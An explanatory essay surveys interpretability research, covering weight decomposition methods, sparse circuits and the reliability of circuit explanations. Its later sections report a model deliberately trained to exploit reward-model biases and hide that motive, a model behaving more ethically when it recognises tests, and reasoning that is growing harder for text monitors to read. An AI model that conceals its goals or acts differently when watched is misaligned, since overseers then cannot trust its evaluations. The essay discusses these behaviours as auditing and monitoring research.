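Suppose the activation is $(1, 1)$. The whole matrix turns it into $(4, 2)$. The part that reads along $(1, 1)$ gets $1 + 1 = 2$ and writes $2 \times (2, 1) = (4, 2)$, which is the full output. The part that reads along $(1, -1)$ gets $1 - 1 = 0$ and writes nothing, so we could delete it without changing the output on this input. On the activation $(1, -1)$, the second part produces the full output and the first writes nothing.

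There are endless other ways to split the same matrix. Taking one column at a time gives

$$\begin{pmatrix}3&0\\0&0\end{pmatrix}+\begin{pmatrix}0&1\\0&2\end{pmatrix}$$

These parts are also rank one, but on $(1, 1)$ they write $(3, 0)$ and $(1, 2)$, so the model needs both. If this matrix only receives multiples of $(1, 1)$ or $(1, -1)$, the earlier split gives a shorter account of what happens on each input. If it only receives multiples of $(1, 0)$ or $(0, 1)$, the column split is better. The weights alone don't determine which split is right, so a decomposition method also has to use the activations that reach them.

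### Four requirements

The most developed method of this kind is adversarial parameter decomposition, or VPD, which Bushnaq and colleagues, half of them at Goodfire, applied to their four-layer research model with 67 million parameters. They write each weight matrix as a sum of rank-one parts, and may use more parts than the matrix has rows or columns, so that the parts can act on features in superposition. They regard the parts as good candidates for the model's real mechanisms if they meet four requirements:

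1. The parts add up to the model's weights.
2. On any one input, as few parts as possible matter.
3. Any selection of parts that includes the ones that matter is enough to produce the model's output.
4. Each part is simple.

To decide which parts matter, the researchers train a second network that reads the model's activations and gives every part a causal importance $g$ between 0 and 1 at every token. A value of 0 means that removing the part, wholly or partly, should leave the output unchanged. A value of 1 means that the part has to stay. They then multiply each part by

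$$m = g + (1-g)\,r, \qquad 0 \le r \le 1$$

and run the model with the altered weights. If $g = 1$, then $m = 1$ whatever $r$ is. If $g = 0$, then $m$ can be anything from 0 to 1. Training penalises any difference between the output probabilities of the altered and the original model, and it also penalises high values of $g$, so a part gets a high value only if the output suffers without it.

The third requirement is the strict one, and the toy matrix shows why it is needed. Add two more parts to the sum, $P$ and $-P$, where $P$ turns $(1, 1)$ into $(10, 0)$. They cancel, so the total is still right, and removing both at once changes nothing. A method that tested only the removal of all supposedly idle parts together could mark both as idle, although neither has anything to do with what the matrix computes. Removing just one reveals the problem, because it shifts the output for $(1, 1)$ by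 10.

Bushnaq and colleagues describe an extreme version, in which someone could invent one part for each training text, built to reproduce the model's output on that text, and mark it as idle everywhere else. These parts would fit the training data perfectly without describing anything inside the model. Requiring the output to stay right with any combination of idle parts present rules out such parts. It also lets explanations accumulate, because the parts needed for one text and those needed for another should together give the right output on both.

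Nobody can test every combination of thousands of parts, so an earlier method from the same line of work, stochastic parameter decomposition, drew the values of $r$ at random. (Its predecessor, attribution-based parameter decomposition, needed even more computing resources because each part was a vector as long as the whole list of weights.) Random draws rarely find the most damaging combination, so VPD also searches for it by adjusting the values of $r$ step by step in whichever direction makes the output worse. This search makes the method adversarial.

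Some rank-one parts still had two unrelated functions, one when $v \cdot x$ was positive and another when it was negative, much like the two poles of a gated neuron. The researchers added a penalty that grows with how often a part matters, which encourages training to split these functions into separate parts.

Each matrix also gets a remainder that makes the sum exact. Training keeps this remainder small and always treats it as removable. The decomposition therefore includes every weight in the matrices it covers, though it may not explain them all. If a secret keyword never appears in the text used to train the decomposition, weights that respond only to that keyword would probably end up in the remainder or in a part that never matters on that text. The method would then not show what those weights do.

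### Ten thousand parts

Bushnaq and colleagues decomposed the 24 attention and MLP matrices of their model, but not its embedding table. They made 38,912 parts available, and training used 9,972 of them. On average, 205 of the used parts, or about 2%, mattered at any one token.

The number of parts VPD used hardly depended on how many were available. In four runs with half to four times the original capacity, 6,500 to 7,000 parts were active at least once per million tokens. Transcoders trained on the same model used nearly all their features, whether they had 4,000 or 32,000. Feature splitting, which makes it hard to say how large an SAE's dictionary should be, does not seem to affect VPD, at least in models of this size.

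The parts reproduce the model imperfectly. Using all of them and leaving out only the remainder gives a loss of 2.72, against 2.71 for the original model. Using only the parts with a causal importance above zero at each token gives a loss of 2.94, which the original model had reached after about 12% of its training. This is a clear loss of ability, but it compares fairly well with other methods. When researchers replaced a single layer of GPT-4 with an SAE of 16 million features, the result matched a model with about 10% of GPT-4's training, whereas here the parts replace every layer.

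The third requirement holds only up to a point. When the search for damaging combinations ran for 20 steps, the output probabilities moved a moderate distance from the original's, a KL divergence of 0.83. (KL divergence measures how far apart two sets of probabilities are, and is 0 when they match.) After 160 steps it was over 25, and the output was unrelated to the original's. Bushnaq and colleagues think a better method would withstand longer searches, but they would not want complete robustness. A long enough search can add up many tiny interferences from circuits that play no real role on the input, and requiring a method to withstand this might force it to reject short explanations that are good enough for any practical purpose. They don't know how much robustness to require.

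They also compared VPD with transcoders on the MLP layers. With their usual training, VPD lost less accuracy than transcoders for the same number of active units. But VPD trains on the model's final output, while transcoders usually train on the activations of one layer, and VPD's advantage disappeared when the researchers gave both the same objective. Transcoders still did well mainly on the objective they had trained on, while VPD did reasonably well on others too. In an intruder test, where a language model has to pick out the passage that doesn't belong with the others, VPD's parts scored about as well as ordinary transcoder features once the researchers ignored causal importances below 0.1. So the parts are no easier to label than features. The argument for them is that they belong to the model's own weights and that the same method works on attention.

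### Attention spread over several heads

An attention head scores pairs of tokens by multiplying a vector called the query, computed from the token that is looking back, with a vector called the key, computed from the earlier token. Once both weight matrices are sums of rank-one parts, the score is a sum over pairs of parts:

$$s_{ij} = \sum_{c,\,c'} (v_c \cdot x_i)\,(u_c \cdot u'_{c'})\,(v'_{c'} \cdot x_j)$$

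Here $c$ indexes the query parts, which read the stream at token $i$, and $c'$ indexes the key parts, which read it at token $j$. The middle product depends on the weights and, in this model, on the distance between the two tokens, so a researcher can take one pair of parts and see how much it adds to the attention between any two tokens.

Each part covers all six heads of its layer, and most parts have substantial weights in several of them. In the second layer, one head gives about 60% of its attention to the previous token, so an analyst working head by head would name it the previous-token head. Much of this behaviour comes from one query part and one key part that matter on nearly every token and act in most of the layer's heads. When the researchers removed the query part, attention to recent tokens fell sharply in every head that had attended strongly to them. The same query part combines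 with a key part for punctuation, brackets and line breaks, and this pair directs several heads to the most recent boundary in the text.

Another query part in this layer responds to verbs such as "is" and "seems". Together with two key parts, it directs attention back to "it" or "there", picking out phrases such as "there is" and "it seems". The matching is crude and sometimes connects a verb to an unrelated "it" in an earlier sentence. Attribution graphs built from transcoders do not include this kind of explanation.

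### "The princess lost her crown"

Given "The princess lost", the model assigns a probability of 0.586 to "her". Bushnaq and colleagues kept the decomposition fixed and recomputed the causal importances to find only the parts that this prediction needs. They found 150 parts.

The largest contributions follow two paths. In the first, the early layers extract the information that the person is female from "princess", and attention in the last layer carries this information to the position of "lost". Removing the part that writes it at the end of the path changes the model's top prediction to "his". In the second, an MLP part responds to the verb "lost" and raises the probability of pronouns that can follow it.

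These two paths consist of about six of the 150 parts. When the researchers repeated the selection without the adversarial search, they got only those six. With everything else removed, the six parts gave "her" a probability of 0.895, which is higher than the model's own. They also worked for "The lady lost her crown". But when the search was allowed to bring back other parts in damaging combinations, the probability fell below 0.0005. The six parts can produce the word on their own, but in the full model other parts are also active, and some of the remaining parts suppress other predictions. Even the 150 are not a complete account, since the search could still lower the probability to 0.443.

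The researchers did the same for "The prince lost his crown", which needed 160 parts. Of the 150 parts in the princess circuit, 95 also appeared in the prince circuit at the same tokens. When they ran the princess sentence with only the six main parts of the prince circuit, the model predicted "his". The masculine pronoun seems to be this model's default, which "princess" has to override.

### Editing the weights by hand

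If a part is a working piece of the model, changing it should change one behaviour and little else. Bushnaq and colleagues tested this on a part in the third layer that activates on the first character of an emoticon, such as the colon in ":)", but rarely on colons elsewhere. They kept the direction it reads from and replaced the direction it writes to with one that raises the score of the letter "o". The edit required no training, and the edited model completes emoticons as surprised faces.

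Goodfire's *Paper Summary* describes the side effects as similar to the low ones of fine-tuning, though with a gap remaining. The measurements favour fine-tuning more than that suggests. The researchers trained LoRA adapters, which are small corrections to the same matrix, to do the same job. An adapter trained on 947 examples disturbed other predictions less than the manual edit did, both near emoticons and in text generally. One trained on only ten examples did better near emoticons and worse elsewhere. The researchers chose emoticons because a few parts seemed to deal with nothing else, and they call the example cherry-picked. Hand editing may still be useful when there are few training examples, or when someone needs to know exactly what the edit changed.

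### Larger models, one matrix at a time

VPD judges its parts mainly by their effect on the model's final output. In a deep model that signal has to pass back through many layers, which is one reason the method is hard to scale. Cao, Pruinelli and Thai (2026), in *Weights Read and Write Features*, proposed activation-supported parameter decomposition, which judges the parts at the output of the matrix they belong to. For an input $x$ the reconstructed output is

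$$\hat{y} = \sum_c g_c\,(v_c \cdot x)\,u_c$$

where each $g_c$ is 0 or 1. The switches come from a sparse autoencoder that trains at the same time as the parts. Feature number 7 of the autoencoder turns on part number 7, so every part is tied from the start to something the activations represent.

Cao and colleagues tried this on one matrix in each of three models, the largest of which was Qwen-3-8B, Alibaba's eight-billion-parameter model. In Qwen-3-8B, they split the output matrix of the attention in layer 17 into 36,864 parts, about 32 of which were active per token. In an intruder test with a chance score of 0.20, these parts scored 0.57 and VPD's parts scored 0.22. They also removed the parts with the strongest effect on a chosen feature. The resulting change was 6.7 times as well confined to that feature as when they removed the same number of random parts. For VPD the figure was 0.9,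 no better than random.

This suggests that VPD won't carry over to large models without changes. It doesn't show that VPD finds nothing in them, because Cao and colleagues ran it themselves on single matrices, in a setting its developers had not tuned it for. In their own method, they dropped VPD's requirement that the parts add up to the weights and its tests with idle parts switched back on, after finding that these gave mixed or worse results. So their parts are easier to label, but nothing guarantees that the short list of active parts is a complete account in the sense that Bushnaq and colleagues wanted. A variant that is essentially a transcoder scored 0.60 on the same intruder test, though its edits were less precise.

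The only model Cao and colleagues decomposed in full was GPT-2 small, which has 12 layers and 124 million parameters. In a sentence such as "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to", GPT-2 small predicts "Mary", and earlier researchers had worked out which attention heads do this. Cao and colleagues did not use that knowledge in training, but they found parts for several of the known steps, including one that detects a repeated name and a pair that steers later heads away from it. Removing that pair from the weights largely suppressed the associated attention pattern. Some parts were coarser than the mechanism seems to be. For example, one responded to any token after a name, although the task only needs the token after "John".

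Yan, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction*, use no auxiliary network at all. They approximate each matrix $W$ as a product $AB$ of two matrices that consist mostly of zeros, choosing them to minimise

$$\mathbb{E}\,\lVert hW - hAB \rVert^2$$

over a sample of activations $h$, with a fixed limit on the number of nonzero entries. Every coordinate between $A$ and $B$ is then a unit that reads from a few inputs and writes to a few outputs. On one matrix of GPT-2 small, a few thousand tokens of text were enough, where transcoders and a modified VPD needed about a million to reach the same accuracy. The original VPD never reached it.

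In four standard tasks, the circuits built from these units needed fewer connections than those of the other methods. Exact factorisations with dense factors needed more, which shows that the benefit comes from the zeros and not from factorising itself. But a short list of connections isn't yet an explanation, because one end of a connection is often an entry of the residual stream, and such entries usually mean little by themselves.

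In the largest model they studied, the 27-billion-parameter Qwen3.5-27B, they again replaced one MLP matrix. When they replaced all 48 attention and MLP matrices of GPT-2 small at once, the errors built up and the loss rose to 3.90. Fine-tuning the nonzero entries brought it down to 3.44, but the circuits then belong to a retrained copy rather than to the original model. They also tried an edit by hand, using the direction that one unit reads from to favour "down" over "left" after "The opposite of up is". The gap between the two logits grew by only 0.216, which multiplied the probability of "down" relative to "left" by about 1.24. The edit had almost no effect on seven unrelated prompts.

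### Training a model to be readable

In a dense model, nearly every neuron connects to every entry of the stream, and many of these connections are interference. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, avoided this by training models at OpenAI in which almost all the weights are zero. A neuron with only a few connections can't spread a concept over the whole stream. After each training step, they kept only the largest entries of each matrix and set the others to zero, keeping fewer as training went on. In the sparsest models, about one weight in a thousand was nonzero.

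The models learned to write Python. The researchers gave them 20 small tasks with two possible answers, such as closing a string with a single or a double quotation mark. For each task, they searched for the smallest set of nodes (neurons, attention channels and the like) that still performed well with every other node fixed at its average value. These circuits had about one sixteenth as many connections as circuits in dense models with the same overall loss.

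The circuit for closing strings has 12 nodes and 9 connections. One neuron in the first layer detects an opening quotation mark, and another distinguishes single from double. Later, an attention head uses the first signal to find the mark and copies the second to the end of the string, where that signal selects the matching character. The researchers worked out three circuits by hand, each in about a day, and had picked those three because the circuits looked simple.

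Another circuit determines whether a list needs one closing bracket or two. An attention head averages an "open bracket" signal over all the text so far, and a later head detects whether the average is high enough for a nested list. Someone who understands this can predict that the model should mistake a nested list for a flat one when the list is very long, because the average drops. The full model, with nothing removed, made this mistake, and so did dense models of similar ability.

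For a given total number of weights, a sparser model has smaller circuits but predicts text less well. Making the model larger while keeping the number of nonzero weights the same improves both, but the researchers had trouble going beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights while keeping the circuits readable. A sparse model also needs 100 to 1,000 times as much computation to train and run as a dense model of comparable ability. *The difference between activation sparsity, circuit sparsity, and weight sparsity*, a later post, presents this as the drawback of an otherwise very straightforward way to ensure that no interference weights remain.

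To study existing models, Gao and colleagues connected a sparse model to a dense one with "bridges", small trained maps that translate activations between the two models at each layer. They trained the pair so that a run could start in one model, finish in the other, and still give the dense model's output. Then they changed the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark from double to single and used a bridge to make the corresponding change in the dense model. The dense model became much more likely to write a single quotation mark. A similar change to a signal for lines that should end in a colon had a weaker effect. The dense model had only four layers, and the researchers call these results preliminary.

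### Single weights

If almost all of a model's weights are zero, perhaps the remaining ones can be explained one at a time. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, tested this on weights in MLP layers. They removed a weight, recorded which predictions changed most, and had a language model write up to 100 short Python functions describing where in the text those changes occurred, for example "the token is a verb of speaking". To test a function, they removed the weight everywhere except where the function applied.

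Suppose that removing a weight raises the loss by 0.010, and that putting it back only where the function applies reduces the rise to 0.002. The function then recovers 80% of the effect. If putting the weight back everywhere else recovers 10%, the score is 80%, the lower of 80% and 100% − 10% = 90%. A weight passes if it scores at least 75% and the function applies to no more than half of all tokens. It also has to hold up on ten stretches of text not shown to the language model.

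In the code model that Gao and colleagues trained, 15% of the nonzero weights passed. The figure was 9.6% in a sparse model trained on simple stories, 1.5% in a dense model with the same architecture, and 0.4% in Pythia-70m. Sparse training clearly helps, and about a quarter of the weights with the largest effects passed. But 85% of the nonzero weights in the best case had no short description that worked, and the descriptions that did work cover only when a weight matters, not what it contributes.

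### How far this is from frontier models

None of these methods has explained a whole model of a size that people use in products.

| Method | Largest whole model | Largest model with one matrix done |
|---|---|---|
| VPD | 67 million parameters | Qwen-3-8B, with near-chance labels |
| Activation-supported decomposition | GPT-2 small, 124 million | Qwen-3-8B, 8 billion |
| Sparse weight decomposition | GPT-2 small, after fine-tuning | Qwen3.5-27B, 27 billion |
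| Weight-sparse training | tens of millions of nonzero weights | none |

The matrix that Cao and colleagues decomposed holds about 17 million weights, or 0.2% of Qwen-3-8B. Kimi K3 has more than 22,000 times as many parameters as GPT-2 small. VPD would also need to find which parts matter with less compute, because the network that predicts the causal importances has over 500 million weights, about eight times as many as the model it helps explain. Bushnaq and colleagues suggest decomposing a model for only one kind of text, which would leave out most parts but take much less compute.

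Gao, posting as leogao (2025), thinks it unlikely that anyone will ever pretrain frontier models with sparse training. The aim is instead to build a fully readable model at about the level of GPT-3, OpenAI's model from 2020, in the hope that it would reveal patterns worth looking for in larger models. The paper also proposes training a sparse model, bridged to a frontier model, on a narrow but important set of texts, such as those involving deception.

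### Do the small circuits match the model?

*Weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, by a researcher in Anthropic's fellowship programme, reproduces the main results of Gao and colleagues but presents evidence that the sparse circuits don't reflect what the models compute.

The search procedure looks for the smallest set of nodes that does well on the task, so it can select a set that reaches the right answer in a different way from the full model. The six parts that predicted "her" more confidently than the full model are an example. Bushnaq and colleagues think much of the published work on circuits has the same weakness, because researchers usually test a circuit only with everything else removed at once.

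Gao and colleagues ran the reverse test and found that removing a circuit's nodes badly damages the model's performance on the circuit's task. The model therefore relies on those nodes, but they could play a different role there than in the small circuit. Gao and colleagues accept that freezing nodes at their average is an imperfect test. The bracket circuit has better support than the others because it predicted a mistake on long lists that the full model turned out to make.

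## How far can explanations of a model's internals be trusted?

The explanation of the bracket circuit predicted a mistake on long lists, and the full model then made that mistake. Few explanations have passed a test like that. The evidence for a circuit is more often an ablation test.

### What an explanation has to pass

Ablation tests check whether a circuit is sufficient by ablating everything else, and whether it is necessary by ablating only the circuit. It is harder to use an explanation to predict the model's behavior on inputs that weren't used to find that explanation.

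Nobody knows the right explanation of an ordinary model in advance, so researchers sometimes train a model to have a particular secret and see whether investigators who haven't been told the secret can find it. Sharkey and colleagues count such deliberately built models, or "model organisms", among the ways to check an interpretability method.

Passing an ablation test shows only that the outputs match. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) calls this behavioural faithfulness. Explanatory faithfulness is stricter, because the explanation also has to follow the same steps as the model. One child may get 6 × 7 = 42 by adding up sevens, while another remembers the answer. An explanation could attribute one child's method to the other and still get every output right.

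### Several circuits for one behaviour

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) gives a small example. A model receives an input of 0 or 1. Two internal parts, A and B, each copy the input, and the model outputs 1 if at least one of them is 1, so the output always equals the input.

If two parts of a model, A and B, are interchangeable, one researcher could set B to zero, find that A alone always gives the right output, and conclude that A is the circuit. Another could set A to zero and conclude that B is the circuit. Both circuits have a perfect score and are as small as possible, so a preference for simplicity can't decide between them.

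The necessity test does catch this. The output stays right when A alone is ablated, so A can't be the whole explanation. In real language models, too, other parts can make up for an ablated one, which researchers call the hydra effect.

But two different circuits can also pass both halves of the test. Add a third copy, C, and let the model output 1 only if at least two of the three copies are 1. Here is what happens when the input is 1 and ablated parts are set to zero:

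| Proposed circuit | Only the circuit working | Only the circuit ablated | Circuit without A | Full model without A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| A and C | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| A, B and C | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

All three circuits are sufficient and necessary. The last two columns separate them, because the smaller circuits fail without A and the real model doesn't. This is a test of completeness. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) gives the general form, in which $F$ is the score on the behaviour, $C$ the circuit, $M$ the model, and $K$ any group of parts within the circuit:

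$$|F(C \setminus K) - F(M \setminus K)| \text{ should be small for every } K \subset C$$

A circuit is complete if damaging any group of its neurons has the same effect as damaging the same group in the full model. Nobody can check this in full for a realistic circuit, because a circuit of 100 neurons has about $10^{30}$ such groups. Completeness can also conflict with minimality. In the example, only the largest circuit is complete, although the smaller ones are enough to produce the behaviour.

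The difference matters to anyone who wants to stop a behaviour. In the model with two copies, an engineer who accepted circuit A as the explanation and deleted it would not stop the behaviour.

Researchers can also set parts to chosen values. If the input is 0 and the researcher forces A to 1, the two-copy model outputs 1, but the circuit consisting of B alone predicts 0. Interventions like this on each part rule out every explanation except A and B together. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* points out that adding interventions can only shrink the set of explanations that fit. The interventions to try were obvious in this example because the redundancy was known. Nobody has a general way to find the right interventions in a large network, where redundant paths may be active on only some inputs.

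### Counting the explanations that fit

In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) examined how common this is in networks that learn from training. They trained networks so small that they could list every possible circuit. One had two hidden layers of three neurons and computed XOR, a function that outputs 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1.

Researchers ran each possible circuit in one tiny network as if it were a network of its own, and 85 made no errors. They then tried to describe what the neurons in these 85 circuits were doing, using only logic gates such as AND and OR. Each circuit had an average of about 536 consistent descriptions, which makes more than 45,000 explanations of the same network.

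They also worked in the other direction, starting from two ways of computing XOR and searching for neurons that might carry out the intermediate steps. To test each match, they replaced the neurons' activations with those from another input and checked whether the output changed as the algorithm predicted. Both algorithms passed this test perfectly, in 159 places in total.

As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit explanations rose from 38 to 910,000. No network had exactly one. Training a network to compute several functions at once lowered the number, perhaps because the network had less spare capacity, but only up to four functions. The researchers also trained a larger network to tell handwritten zeros from ones, and found 3,209 working circuits in its last few layers alone.

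These counts exaggerate the problem somewhat. The 85 circuits only had to be sufficient, and a necessity or completeness test would have eliminated some of them. The interchange test is stricter, but more than one answer passed it too. Whether the numbers carry over to language models is an open question, and Méloux and colleagues say that anyone who thinks they don't should show why.

Whether an explanation needs to be unique may depend on how it is used. Physicists use two formulations of classical mechanics that describe the world differently but make the same predictions. Similarly, if someone only wants to steer a model, it may not matter which of two working explanations they use. The choice matters when they rely on the explanation outside the tested cases, because two explanations that make the same predictions on the tested inputs can make different predictions on new ones.

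### Searching for a circuit, and scoring it

Researchers can't list every circuit in a language model. Even if circuits consisted only of whole attention heads, Pythia-1b's 128 heads would allow about $3 \times 10^{38}$ candidates. *Circuit Stability Characterizes Language Model Generalization* (2025) describes the search for the smallest circuit as intractable, citing work by Federico Adolfi and colleagues, and notes that practical methods approximate it. The circuits those methods find can depend heavily on the performance measure and on the cutoff for leaving out a connection.

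A common approximation is greedy. It removes one part, keeps the removal if the model still behaves well enough, and moves on to the next. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) proves that several searches of this kind can fail to find a minimal circuit, using a network with three hidden parts:

$$v_1 = \text{ReLU}(x), \quad v_2 = \text{ReLU}(x), \quad v_3 = x, \qquad \text{output} = v_1 - v_2 + v_3$$

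For inputs between 0 and 1, the output is $x$. At $x = 0.5$, the output is 0 without $v_1$, 1 without $v_2$, and 0 without $v_3$. Removing any one part changes the output, so the search keeps all three. But $v_1$ and $v_2$ cancel, so removing both would still give 0.5 from $v_3$ alone.

Studies also differ in how they score a finished circuit. In *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust*, Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024) list six decisions involved in an ablation test, including what to ablate (a whole attention head or a single connection), at which tokens, and what value to use as a replacement. They compared the methods of seven earlier studies and found no two alike.

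In the two-copy model, two standard kinds of ablation give the same circuit different scores. Suppose the input is 1 half the time, and the proposed circuit is A. If the researcher sets B to zero, the circuit is right 100% of the time. If the researcher instead gives B its value from another random input, the model wrongly outputs 1 whenever the true input is 0 and the other input is 1. That happens a quarter of the time, so the circuit scores 75%.

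Miller and colleagues ran such comparisons on published circuits, including the GPT-2 circuit that picks "Mary" as the person John gives a drink to. The researchers who found that circuit described it as a set of connections but tested it by ablating whole heads. Its score changed considerably with the method, as did the scores of other known circuits.

Faithfulness scores differ partly because different ablations test different things. Replacing activations with averages or with activations from similar sentences preserves what the sentences have in common, while replacing them with zeros means the circuit has to supply the grammar too. A faithfulness score therefore means little unless the researcher says exactly how they did the ablation.

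An analyst who wants a particular result could pick whichever of these methods produces it, and even honest analysts could end up with different circuits. *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) argues that this makes circuits poor evidence in a formal filing, where the reader needs to know that another competent analyst would have reached the same conclusion. In that paper, different defensible choices produced circuits that were not functionally interchangeable, so they were not just several descriptions of the same mechanism.

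### Explaining a random network

In 2009 neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. The standard analysis falsely detected activity related to the people's emotions because it made thousands of comparisons without correcting for their number.

One control for interpretability methods is to run them on a network with random weights. Such a network has learned nothing, so any explanation of its abilities is spurious. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* collects cases in which probes, sparse autoencoders and circuit searches all gave plausible results for random networks.

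It also proposes a test. Apply the method to the real model and to $B$ copies with random weights, and count how many of the copies score at least as well as the real one. Then

$$p = \frac{1 + \text{number of random copies that score at least as well}}{B+1}$$

With 100 copies, the smallest possible value is about 0.01. In one experiment, probes read the activations of BERT, an older Google language model, to tell positive film reviews from negative ones. The probes did much better than guessing at every layer, but no layer was distinguishable from the random copies. This can happen because a random network still gives "terrible" a vector of its own, and a probe can learn that this vector tends to appear in bad reviews. The probe's success shows that the information is in the text, but it is almost no evidence of what training added.

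Other findings survived comparison with random layers. In a small Pythia model, probes for the location of place names explained about 45% of the variation in coordinates from the embeddings alone. Passing the embeddings through random layers lowered that figure, and the trained model's final layers did clearly better than the random ones. So the trained layers do something with geographic information, but a comparison with guessing would have credited them with much of the information already in the embeddings.

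### A planted motive

The best-known test with a planted answer is Anthropic's *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025). It used a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku that adds chocolate to recipes because it has learned that reward models score chocolate highly. The same version later served to test natural language autoencoders.

The researchers made up 52 such biases and used generated documents to teach the model that reward models really have them. They trained it to exploit 47 of the biases, but it also exploited the five left out of this training, which is good evidence of a general motive rather than 47 separate habits. At first the model readily admitted what it was doing, so they also trained it never to admit it.

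Four teams who knew none of this then investigated the model. One team got no training data, while the others could search a representative sample of it. After exploring the model freely, each team received one of the 52 behaviours and had to explain its root cause and list the other behaviours with the same cause.

Three teams succeeded, and the one without training data failed. The successful teams chatted with the model and catalogued its odd replies, asked it to rate its own personality (it gave itself 8.5 out of 10 for sycophancy), and began its answers for it with text that looked like a secret notepad. Some also used sparse autoencoders (SAEs). The decisive step was finding the few documents that had taught the model about the biases. After that, a team could read the list of biases in them or ask the model for it.

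The fastest team needed one researcher and 90 minutes. The researcher gave the model text saying that the assistant was an AI "with potentially concerning behaviors", looked at which SAE features became active, and found one for reward-model biases. Anthropic then searched for the same text with an ordinary semantic search, which ranks documents by how close their meaning is to a query, and found the incriminating documents just as well. The team's success therefore doesn't by itself show that the SAE had extracted something the model was hiding.

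SAEs did better in one case where the query did not reveal the model's motive. A search with the chocolate omelette recipe returned more recipes. But some of the SAE features active while the model wrote that recipe were for reward-model biases, and turning them on and off changed whether the model put chocolate in the omelette. This is stronger evidence than a matching document because the intervention links the motive to the behaviour.

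Four teams and one model are too few to rank the methods, and Anthropic advises against doing so. A real flaw also may not come from a small set of documents.

### Do the tools beat plain questioning?

The auditing game gives no clear answer because the teams with interpretability tools also had the training data, and Anthropic found a trick that needed no view of the internals. The model had learned not to reveal its hidden motive when speaking as the assistant. When the researchers had it write the user's side of the conversation as well, the "user" sometimes asked exactly the right question about that motive.

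In 2026, natural language autoencoders sometimes led an AI agent to the motive without access to the training data, which the human team had failed to do. They did better at this than other interpretability tools, but that comparison doesn't show how well a skilled human interrogator would have done.

Examining a model's internals has the clearest advantage over behavioural tests when the model behaves differently because it is being tested. Anthropic's standard alignment tests found an unusually low misalignment rate of 0% in Claude Sonnet 4.5, but the model had become much better at recognising tests and was choosing the most ethical action in them. *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (Nanda, 2025) describes how researchers recorded activations on prompts such as "you're in a test" and "you are talking to a real user", then subtracted the difference while the model ran. The rate of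 misaligned behaviour rose to roughly 8%.

More questions of the same kind would not have revealed this, because the model would have recognised them as tests too. The method that worked was one of the simplest in the field and required neither a dictionary of features nor a circuit. It only partly removed the model's awareness of being tested, so 8% is not the true rate either.

### Two laboratories change direction

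This case was central to Google DeepMind's decision to give up full reverse-engineering as its team's main aim. Neel Nanda, Josh Engels and six colleagues announced the decision on 1 December 2025 in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*.

They gave several reasons. Near-complete reverse-engineering still seemed far out of reach, and past successes had come from partial understanding. Their 2024 work on SAEs had also taught them how easy it is to mistake a better score for progress. They had worked for months to make SAEs reconstruct activations more accurately without knowing how much accuracy would be useful, and they learned much more once they tried to use SAEs for specific tasks. Recent models had also begun to show behaviours worth investigating, such as recognising when they are being tested.

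The team now chooses a "proxy task", an objective task that researchers can attempt today and that would give real evidence of progress towards a larger goal. For example, if the goal is to make future models believe they aren't being tested, the proxy task could be to suppress test awareness in a current model. Researchers start with the simplest methods, such as prompting and probes, and build something more complicated only if these fail. They can still follow their curiosity, but Nanda aims to check after two weeks whether it has led to anything they can confirm with an objective task.

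The post does not call ambitious reverse-engineering useless or ask others to stop. Nanda is blunter in a passage quoted in *Interview Neel Nanda on the race to read AI minds*, where he says he sees no realistic world in which researchers understand enough to give the "robust guarantees" some people want.

Anthropic's team followed a year later. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) wrote on 3 December that the team had mainly worked on a long-term programme to break models into understandable parts and describe how those parts interact. Over the past year, it had moved towards work likely to help with safety immediately or within six to 18 months, and towards describing models at other levels of abstraction.

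One reason is that models' written reasoning is becoming less revealing. Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers monitor that text for signs of trouble. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing down the steps, and that OpenAI found GPT-6 Astra's reasoning harder to monitor than its predecessor GPT-5.6 Sol's. If more of the work happens inside the model, monitors that read only text will miss more, so the team wants to have activation monitors ready. The other main reason is that AI systems have caused incidents, and people need to know why they happened.

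Both teams moved towards practical work, DeepMind mostly because of what the old programme had failed to deliver, and Anthropic mostly because of new needs.

Much of this monitoring relies on probes. Running a second language model to check every conversation can double the cost of a service, while a probe adds almost nothing to the cost because it uses activations the model already computes. In January 2026 Anthropic and Google DeepMind independently described how to make probes reliable enough for production, and arrived at very similar designs, according to *AI Safety at the Frontier Paper Highlights of January 2026* (2026). Developers can measure how often a probe that flags dangerous requests is right, which is hard to do for a circuit, but the probe doesn't explain anything.

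Activation monitors will be most valuable when models write down less of their reasoning, but that is also when they will be hardest to check. Researchers have often confirmed a reading of the activations by comparing it with what the model wrote or did, and they will then have less to compare it with.

### Is full understanding still worth pursuing?

Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, and Laura Hiscott argued in a May 2025 essay, *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability*, that the original project was a mistake from the start. They compare large models to other complex systems, such as the weather, whose behaviour nobody explains by following each small part. A model can take up terabytes, so they argue that any explanation short enough for a person to grasp would have to leave out nearly everything in it. They would rather study models from the top down,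 by looking at how whole patterns of activity represent things like honesty and then controlling those patterns. When DeepMind's team announced its change of direction, Hendrycks said that he had been sceptical for years and that the outcome was foreseeable.

The size of a model is a persuasive reason to doubt that one person could understand all of it. The argument is weaker against many people, or many AI agents, each understanding a piece, which is how people understand an operating system. It also doesn't apply to explaining one behaviour, as was done with the bracket circuit. The results on non-identifiability are a more serious difficulty, because they apply even to single behaviours in networks of a few neurons.

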